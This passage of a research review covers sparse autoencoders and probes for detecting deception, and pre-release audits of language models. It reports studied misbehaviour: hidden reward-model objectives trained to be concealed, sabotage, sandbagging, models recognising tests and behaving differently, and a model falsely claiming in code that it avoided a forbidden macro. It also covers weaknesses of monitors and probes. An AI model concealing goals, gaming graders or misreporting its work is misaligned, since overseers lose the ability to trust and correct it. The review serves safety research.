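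A latent did clearly better than logistic regression in one case, where many of the labels seemed to be wrong. The researchers noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and often seemed to be correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, apparently because it had learned less from the labelling mistakes. Logistic regression could also reveal the faulty labels, but the existing tools for browsing latents made them easier to notice.

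### Tests on lies

In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported training a linear probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. They also tried SAE probes, which did worse.

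Later studies found that probes transfer less well between some kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used four of Apollo's datasets and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe only on deception in role-play. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on each test's own kind of deception scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the deception, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction.

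To find a better probe, Yoo and Skapars divided the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they varied most. A language model with no access to the test data compared the examples at both extremes of each component, described how they differed, and judged whether the difference would carry over to other kinds of deception. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.71 to 0.88 on the harder insider-trading test, and from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging.

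This is some of the best support for the idea that interpretable parts make detectors generalise better. It is also close to the test that Marks proposed, with a language model doing the reading. But the parts did not come from an SAE, and the experiment covered only one model and one source of training data.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE latents with ordinary activations directly. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the AUROC figures for Gemma 2 27B:

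| What the model lies about | Linear probe | SAE probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Answers to questions on dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE made little difference, and neither probe was good enough to use. The last column, which comes from activations recorded after a follow-up question, suggests that the main obstacle was the training data. A probe trained on one kind of lie learned little that applied to the others.

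Some results were much worse than guessing. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the linear probe's AUROC for lies about dangerous knowledge was about 0.13, meaning that it scored the honest reply as more deceptive in about 87% of pairs of honest and deceptive replies. Reversing the scores would produce a good detector, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples of that kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a direction that points the opposite way when a model hides knowledge for safety reasons.

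They also tried a technique that Apollo had reported as nearly perfect. Researchers ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in the answer "No", and apply a probe to that answer. On Gemma 2 27B, the technique's AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.58 across the four kinds of lie. A detector that works well on the lies its developers had in mind can therefore work poorly on others.

### Separating replies is not detecting lies

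DeLeeuw and colleagues found that the latents labelled as related to deception were mostly inactive while models lied in a party game. They had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared the activations of all latents when it traded and when it refused. Plots of the activations showed two fairly distinct groups.

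The researchers took this as a sign that unlabelled latents could help assess risk. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". This difference may only reflect that one reply contains a trade and the other does not, which is clear from reading the replies. The researchers did not test a classifier on new prompts or compare the latents with a linear probe.

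*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* has a similar limitation. Its 112 "deception features" came from tracing the influence of words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in prompts that told Qwen3-4B to keep a password secret. Weakening the ten most common features made the model reveal the password in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made it withhold the password in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but reveal it in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

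The study presents these features as a step towards early detection. However, it did not measure how often they were active during honest replies or compare them with a linear probe. All the prompts mentioned secrecy, so features that respond to secrecy as a topic would have appeared whether or not the model complied.

### Monitoring topics

SAE detectors have done better with subjects that are easy to define. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built a monitor that labels each token a model writes with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. They trained it on 7,000 synthetic conversations and tested it on two small Gemma 3 models. A company could use the monitor to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice.

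The best versions scored about 97% on a measure that gives each topic equal weight and counts both missed tokens and false alarms. Monitors that used the models' ordinary activations were just as accurate. With Gemma 3 4B, for instance, one design scored 96.4% with a fixed set of latents and 96.3% without an SAE. When the models wrote their own replies, most versions assigned 90% to 98% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

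The SAE's advantage was that it allowed smaller monitors. For Gemma 3 4B, monitors with a fixed set of latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for monitors that used ordinary activations. The SAE figures leave out the 3.8 million parameters needed to compute the chosen latents. With those included, the SAE version of the largest monitor is still about 3.5 times smaller, but for another design the SAE version is only about a quarter smaller. The SAE monitors' inputs also have labels, which an engineer can use to investigate why a monitor made a mistake.

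Mallagundla and Patel mention other positive results. The Japanese company Rakuten used SAE probes to find personal data in real traffic, and these transferred from synthetic training data better than other probes did. Another group found that SAE latents outperformed ordinary activations at classifying unsafe text, although Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that the group's ordinary probes used only one token. These results are only weak evidence about deception, because personal data and business topics are visible in the text and a lie may not be.

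### When nobody has labelled examples

All the probes described so far need examples of what they are meant to detect. An SAE does not, which is the strongest argument for using one in safety work, where the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has seen.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used SAEs to detect unsafe content without any unsafe examples. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each model, grouped them by their latent activations, and kept only the latents that were active most often. The method treats a new example as suspicious if its activations are far from the centre of the nearest group. A second version measures how badly an SAE adapted to that group reconstructs the example.

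On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the two SAE versions had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, while a linear probe trained on unsafe examples had 0.97 to 0.99. The difference was larger when each method flagged 5% of safe examples by mistake. At that rate, the SAE methods caught between 26% and 72% of the unsafe examples, and the linear probe caught at least 90%. A standard statistical method without an SAE did about as well as the SAE methods on average, and it was the best unsupervised method on two of the five models.

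Unfamiliar examples are not always dangerous. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text, the AUROC of the simpler SAE method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones raised it above 0.96. That may be a practical compromise for a company that has seen a few attacks, but the method then needs unsafe examples, which it was supposed to do without. The tests covered harmful requests, hate speech and jailbreaks, but not lies.

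Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Detecting harmful intent involves acting on a known concept, because the researchers already know what they are looking for. SAEs should be expected to do worse at such tasks, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations and usually contains less. In their view, the negative results are therefore weak evidence of how well SAEs discover unknown concepts.

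Their main example of discovery concerns news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, found the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each one, and had a language model label those latents. The labels became hypotheses about what attracts readers, and they were better than hypotheses produced without an SAE. An unreliable latent does less harm here than in a detector, because researchers can check the hypothesis it suggests against the headlines directly, without using the latent.

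This is a good defence of SAEs as research tools, and audits have since used them for discovery, but it is a weaker defence of using them to detect deception. In the headline study, the researchers knew how much engagement each headline received and lacked only an explanation. Someone looking for unknown deception usually has no record of which replies were deceptive. Researchers could still use an SAE to help build a detector. They could examine the latents that are active when a model behaves strangely, form a hypothesis about deception, collect examples and train a linear probe, which would then work without the SAE.

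Nanda agreed that discovery was the most promising use of SAEs but was unsure whether it should be the field's main focus. Marks guessed that discovering unexpected problems accounted for only about 35% of the value he expected from interpretability. Another participant in the same discussion questioned whether SAEs were better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that use only a model's outputs, which need fewer resources and no access to the model's activations.

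### One lie in 10,000

When deception is rare, even a detector much better than most of those discussed here raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, roughly as Apollo's probe did on Apollo's own tests. In a million answers, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 honest answers, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

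Counting alarms wouldn't reveal whether the model ever lies. A completely honest model would trigger about 10,000 alarms in a million answers, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 100. The lying model triggers about 10,098, which is well within the normal range.

The detector could still be useful as a filter. It cuts the answers that someone has to check from a million to about 10,000 and misses only one of the 100 lies. If a second detector was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about half of the answers that both flagged would be lies. But two probes trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging honest discussions of fraud. A different kind of check, such as reading the model's written reasoning, would work better as the second detector.

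Researchers rarely report the figures needed for this calculation. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that detectors in real use need strict limits on false alarms, but leave this to future work. Differences in AUROC between SAE probes and linear probes can also be misleading. When lies are rare, a detector needs to perform well at very low false-alarm rates, which are a tiny part of the range AUROC averages over.

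### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In May 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability alone would not provide a reliable way to find deceptive AI. He was criticising a view he had once held, that people must look inside a model because its behaviour proves little. On this view, a sufficiently capable deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal reasoning should be much harder.

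Nanda accepted that behaviour is weak evidence but thought this argument held interpretability to a lower standard. Even if a model doesn't try to hide its thoughts, interpretability has serious problems, including superposition and errors in the available tools. It is especially bad at proving that something is absent. Researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether there is none or they missed it, and it is unclear how much of a model they would have to understand to be confident.

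He concluded that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommended combining many imperfect methods that are unlikely to fail together. Interpretability would be one of them, though probably not his first choice. He considered it easier to have another model read an AI's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Other behavioural methods include setting traps that tempt a model to misbehave and questioning several copies of it separately to look for inconsistencies.

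Several readers agreed with the conclusion but doubted parts of the alternative. One pointed out that future models may reason in a form people can't read, which would make monitoring their written reasoning useless. Another thought Nanda was asking for too much, because developers might only need to know whether deception was becoming more or less common from one model to the next. A detector with many false alarms could be good enough for that if its error rate stayed the same across models, but detectors transfer poorly between different kinds of lie, so a constant error rate is hard to assume.

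A third reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem of proving absence by running only the part they understood, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda doubted this was feasible because he thought an SAE's reconstruction could carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its latents, or through latents whose labels aren't quite accurate. He was less sure how far his pessimism applied to research done by AI systems, which might make breakthroughs he could not predict.

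## Auditing models before release

A model audit is a structured search for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, usually before the model's release. SAEs are better suited to auditing than to automatic detection, because an auditor mainly needs leads and can check them by other means.

### What an auditor can claim

An auditor may report, for example, that a coding assistant inserts security flaws when it works for a particular customer. A few reproducible transcripts are enough to prove this, regardless of what led the auditor to look for it, so even a mislabeled latent can be useful.

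An auditor may also explain a behaviour that people have already noticed. This takes more evidence, because the auditor should show that the proposed cause is present when the behaviour occurs and that removing the cause stops the behaviour. But the auditor knows what needs explaining and can compare cases with and without the behaviour.

Showing that a model has no serious hidden problem is much harder than showing that it has one, because no transcript can prove that a problem is absent. The strength of an all-clear depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose the estimated chance that a model has a hidden goal is 20% before the audit. If an audit that catches half of all such goals finds nothing, the estimate falls only to about 11%. To bring it down to 1%, the audit would have to catch about 96% of them.

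Enumerative safety would have checked every feature in a model, so auditors wouldn't have needed to estimate how often they detect problems. Without a complete list of features, they need to know this detection rate, and they can't measure it on ordinary models because nobody knows what problems those contain. Researchers therefore plant problems in test models and see whether auditors find them.

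### The blind auditing game

The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was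 doing so. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on preferences it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim as well as the 47 preferences.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

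*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as evidence that interpretability can uncover hidden goals. But the winning teams had the training data as well as interpretability tools, so we can't tell from comparing the teams which of the two mattered.

An SAE could lead an auditor to the goal in four steps:

1. The auditor asks the model for something ordinary, such as an omelette recipe, and notices an odd ingredient.
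2. The auditor checks which latents are active, especially on the token that marks the start of the model's reply, where latents related to reward models often appear.
3. The auditor reads the passages in the SAE's training text on which one of these latents is most active. Some of them come from the documents about the invented study.
4. The auditor tests the idea in conversation, by checking whether the model acts on other preferences from the study.

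The third step works only if the SAE's training text includes those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that an SAE used this way may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating data.

Later experiments support this concern. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. But the agents failed when their SAE was trained on text without the synthetic documents.

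Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate, whatever other tools the agent had. It showed latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

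The goal was also easy to find without an SAE. Agents that could search the first stage's training text often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the second stage and looked mainly there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which also reconstructs activations but uses a written description in place of latents. One copy of the model describes an activation vector in a few paragraphs, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Agents with an NLA found the hidden goal even without training data, because the model's habits were described in some of the NLA's output as known biases of reward models.

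The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the invented study. A developer auditing its own models would have the same advantage. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer produced text about particular habits but not about reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to prefer one layer to the other.

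### AuditBench

The game tested one planted goal in one model. *AuditBench* covers 56 models, which Sheshadri and colleagues made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia, invented citations about AI safety, and faked solutions to impossible programming problems.

The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of concealment alone or with penalties for confessing as well. This gave four versions of each behaviour.

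The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

The best tools did not look inside the model at all. They relied on three tricks:

- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply.
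- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message.
- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text outside the chat format.

These tricks helped only when a second AI generated many varied prompts for them:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
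| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tricks without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which a model writes the user's message, exposed models that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise. These models often invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies. None of the tools that used the models' internals helped expose this behaviour.

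SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The strongest tools that used the model's internals were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering based on confessions. Even these did worse than the best behavioural tools.

For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 general questions and collected the 50 most active latents on each token. They discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the SAE tool raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the behavioural tools in 15.

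In another case, the agent failed to follow up on a good clue from the SAE. A model that faked programming solutions had an active latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers directly into its programs.

A more skilful auditor might have followed up the clue, so the benchmark partly measures how well one small agent uses each tool. The SAEs were also public ones made for the original Llama model. But Sheshadri and colleagues had filtered the SAE output to make it easier to use. A tool that needs an expert to interpret it is also less useful when a company has many models to audit.

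The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Models trained on documents and shown only examples of concealment were the easiest to audit. Tools that used model internals raised the average success rate on these from 40.2% to 46.9%. The hardest models had been trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

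These rates are far too low for an audit to rule out a hidden problem. If a model has a 20% chance of having one, an audit that finds nothing would reduce that chance to about 10% at the best tool's average rate of 58%, and to about 16% at the rate for the hardest models. Even these figures are optimistic, because the agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had something to find. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a normal model.

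### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

SAEs have done better at explaining known behaviour. Early in 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used an SAE to investigate why.

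"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused misalignment, just as training on insecure code did. The researchers then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pre-training text. They used 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, to compare latent activations before and after the harmful training. They took the 1,000 latents whose activations had risen most, steered the model with each, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

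The strongest latent, named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models with harmful training. Most of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction, so someone searching the labels for "malicious intent" would probably have missed them.

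Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them unpleasant. When the model is then trained on bad advice, imitating a character who gives bad advice makes those answers more likely, so training strengthens that character. The model also picks up the character's other habits, including ones unrelated to the advice.

Evidence beyond the latents' labels supports this explanation. Steering worked in both directions, and the same latents appeared across many kinds of harmful training. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar latents in four open models. Steering with single latents made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62%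 of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates.

Wang and colleagues also hoped that the toxic-persona latent could give early warning of misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

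This was a warning about the training data, because the models trained on 5% bad examples had not shown any misalignment. A developer could also check the data directly. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though a reader might not recognise subtly wrong medical advice.

A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona latent had become more active. Other behavioural tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. This result is closer to what an auditor wants because the latent responded to a problem that the main test missed, although the other tests found it without an SAE.

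Wang and colleagues said that SAEs had let them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, but they also called this a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it on demand and had a set of 44 questions that revealed it. They compared a model before and after a short period of narrow training, so the misbehaviour was likely to be among the largest changes. When they ranked latents using only the training examples, without the questions, the toxic-persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they did not know how someone unaware of the misbehaviour would confirm which of the 100 mattered.

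### SAE latents in system cards

Anthropic made a similar before-and-after comparison when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The main worry was that the model often recognised safety tests and said so, which made its good scores a less reliable guide to how it would behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early version of the model with the final one to find the latents whose activity rose most on tests of misbehaviour. Researchers picked out four: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text", and "rationalism and AI safety". On honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the activity of the "fake or suspicious content" latent rose more than that of any other, even before the model began its reply.

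The same lists included latents for fragments of words, JavaScript code and colons after field names. The ranking did not separate these from the latents related to testing, so people had to choose which mattered. They also replaced several automatic labels with their own.

Anthropic then tested whether the latents affected behaviour. The researchers also included six related latents and four directions computed without an SAE. They computed one of these four directions by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They suppressed each direction in turn while the model responded to 100 honeypots.

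When no directions were suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of cases it wrote that it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these comments less frequent, and suppressing some of them also caused misbehaviour in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Ten random latents of the same strength had a smaller effect on the comments and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not alone explain the result.

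In longer automated audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent had some of the strongest effects. In one scenario, the model managed a mine that was poisoning downstream villages. It normally identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part, but with the latent suppressed it kept maximising production and described the harm to villagers as an acceptable trade-off.

Suppression had less effect in other tests. It raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in a test involving research sabotage, and caused none in one about financial crime. In an earlier version of the model, examined without steering, the four latents only weakly predicted when it would misbehave. The researchers also could not rule out that the directions combined test recognition with good behaviour itself.

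The SAE work therefore weakened the case that good test scores meant good behaviour in real use, but Anthropic still considered Sonnet 4.5 very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended that examining models' internals become a standard part of safety checks before release.

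Some of these findings did not require SAEs. The model's own comments had already revealed the problem, and directions computed from pairs of sentences had effects similar to those of SAE features. In the system card's example of a model deleting incriminating files, the researchers had suppressed one of these simpler directions. The SAE's main contribution was to show that related concepts had become more active during training, without anyone having to specify them in advance.

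By 2026, Anthropic was using SAE latents alongside newer methods. Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. Because of this, researchers suspected, and then found, training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

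In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis using SAE latents showed that the model had computed a number ending in 91 before it called the tool, and relied more on that number than on the tool's output. This finding made planned deception a less likely explanation. An auditor who searched only for signs of deception could have reached the wrong conclusion.

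Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) has a section on large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, this monitoring used SAE latents with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers also used directions for emotions and an earlier form of NLA. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, which few people would have predicted from the labels.

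In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use a macro, a shortcut that automates steps in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions showed it thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, though it never wrote about doing so. The false statement was visible in the code, and the NLA descriptions added evidence about the intent behind it.

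NLAs have also partly replaced earlier methods of measuring whether a model recognises tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they showed signs of recognition in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, they showed such signs in two of 50 transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic plans to include this check in future audits.

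NLA descriptions are easier to read than a list of latents, but they need confirming just as much. They often include invented details, such as the name of a historical document that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across several tokens. They checked their main examples with other methods, including SAE latents, so SAEs are now used partly to verify the output of this newer method.

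Later system cards still use interpretability to answer particular questions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity shows it recognises these actions as wrong. However, the overall verdicts depend largely on behaviour. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far, based on an automated behavioural audit. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

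### Planted problems and natural ones

Success with planted behaviours may overstate how well the same tools work on problems that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on one subject, and *AuditBench* cites evidence that such training changes a small part of the model's activity in a way that is easy to read. A natural problem might develop gradually from millions of unrelated examples and produce no such change. There may also be no document that describes it, whereas there was one for the invented Oxford study.

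Anthropic has tested three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. It asked AI systems to predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as the cause of an error. Some of these predictors could read only the transcript, while others could also query one of the tools five times. None of the tools improved on the transcript alone, for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor. In one example, an NLA correctly reported that the model was generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, but tools of this kind add little when the transcript already contains enough to work out the answer.

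Planted problems can also be harder to find than natural ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained to resist confessing, which a model with an accidental fault would not be. The faulty examples that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian left a clear and persistent trace in its activity. But people noticed that behaviour first and used the tools to explain it, so the case doesn't show how well the tools find natural problems nobody has noticed.

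Behavioural audits also struggle with hidden problems. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, such as by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

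Bowman judged all five models correctly, and was more than 97% sure about each of the three saboteurs. Unlike *AuditBench*, this test included harmless models, and Bowman put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both. The automated summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts among thousands, and went unnoticed until a person read the ones with the worst scores.

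The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, and some stated their goal in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recognised the audit might behave well until it was released. Their result is good evidence that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, but it gives no detection rate for a model that hides its sabotage.

### The assurances regulators ask for

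The possibility of concealment also leads Seth and Sankarapu to argue that behavioural tests can't tell regulators what they want to know. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. Many ask developers for evidence about things such as hidden objectives and loss of control, but outside evaluators usually see only how a model behaves.

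The central argument is that a model that hides a goal throughout testing produces the same record as a model with no such goal. If both are certain to pass, passing is no evidence of which one we have. If the chance of a hidden goal was 20% before testing, it would still be 20% afterwards, however many tests the model passed.

Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to claims that something is absent. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for measuring bias, robustness or whether a model has a particular ability. One objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of tests and documented safety arguments, without proof that nothing can go wrong. They reply that engineers understand how those products fail and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate, but that nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI models.

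The argument is strongest for a model that conceals its goal perfectly. Real models may conceal theirs imperfectly, and *AuditBench* showed that varied prompts can expose many behaviours that a model does not disclose. Behavioural tools also performed better there than tools that examined model internals. The weakness of behavioural evidence therefore doesn't by itself make interpretability a better source of assurance, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide the assurance that behavioural evidence lacks.

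One proposal is for a voluntary trial in which an outside evaluator checks three kinds of internal evidence on a secure computer. The evaluator would train a linear probe for the relevant property, disable parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after safety training. SAEs are not among the three methods, and the proposal cites several of the negative results about them. Requiring all three methods to agree would reduce the risk of relying on a misleading one.

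The trial would cover only claims that an evaluator can test on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. A model could pass and still have a hidden objective that none of the examples revealed. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the trial might fail to produce reliable evidence, and argue that governments should in that case narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

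## How the safety case reached funders, laboratories and new researchers

Interpretability research was attracting money in the hope that it would help auditors before anyone had a working SAE for a language model. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their designers intended. Chris Olah wrote the interpretability section of the call for proposals.

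### The 2021 call for proposals

Olah (2021) thought testing would catch the safety problems developers could anticipate, and human feedback would probably fix them. He saw no equally clear answer to problems nobody had thought to test for, or to a model that behaved well only during training.

Software engineers catch many unanticipated problems by reading code. Nobody can read a neural network this way, but Olah compared its parameters to the low-level instructions of a computer program. If researchers could reverse engineer the parameters into algorithms people understand, auditors might catch unanticipated problems the same way.

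Most work on bias concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, but researchers studying CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, had found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, disability and mental health. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Chris Olah considered this a proof of concept for finding problems that people were not looking for. It does show that this is possible, though a neuron for religion is probably much easier to recognise than a plan to deceive.

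The methods of the time were far from ready to audit a language model. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters. Researchers had explained only about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the best-understood network. Olah hoped that finding larger structures would shorten the work. As an example of a big success, he imagined discovering that 0.1% of a model handled all its social reasoning, so any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there.

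He also asked for research on polysemantic neurons, because they make auditing harder. If a neuron for "female" strengthens one for "nurse" and weakens one for "doctor", an auditor would suspect bias. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees strengthens one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, it is much less clear what to conclude. Two years later, researchers were presenting SAEs as a solution to this problem.

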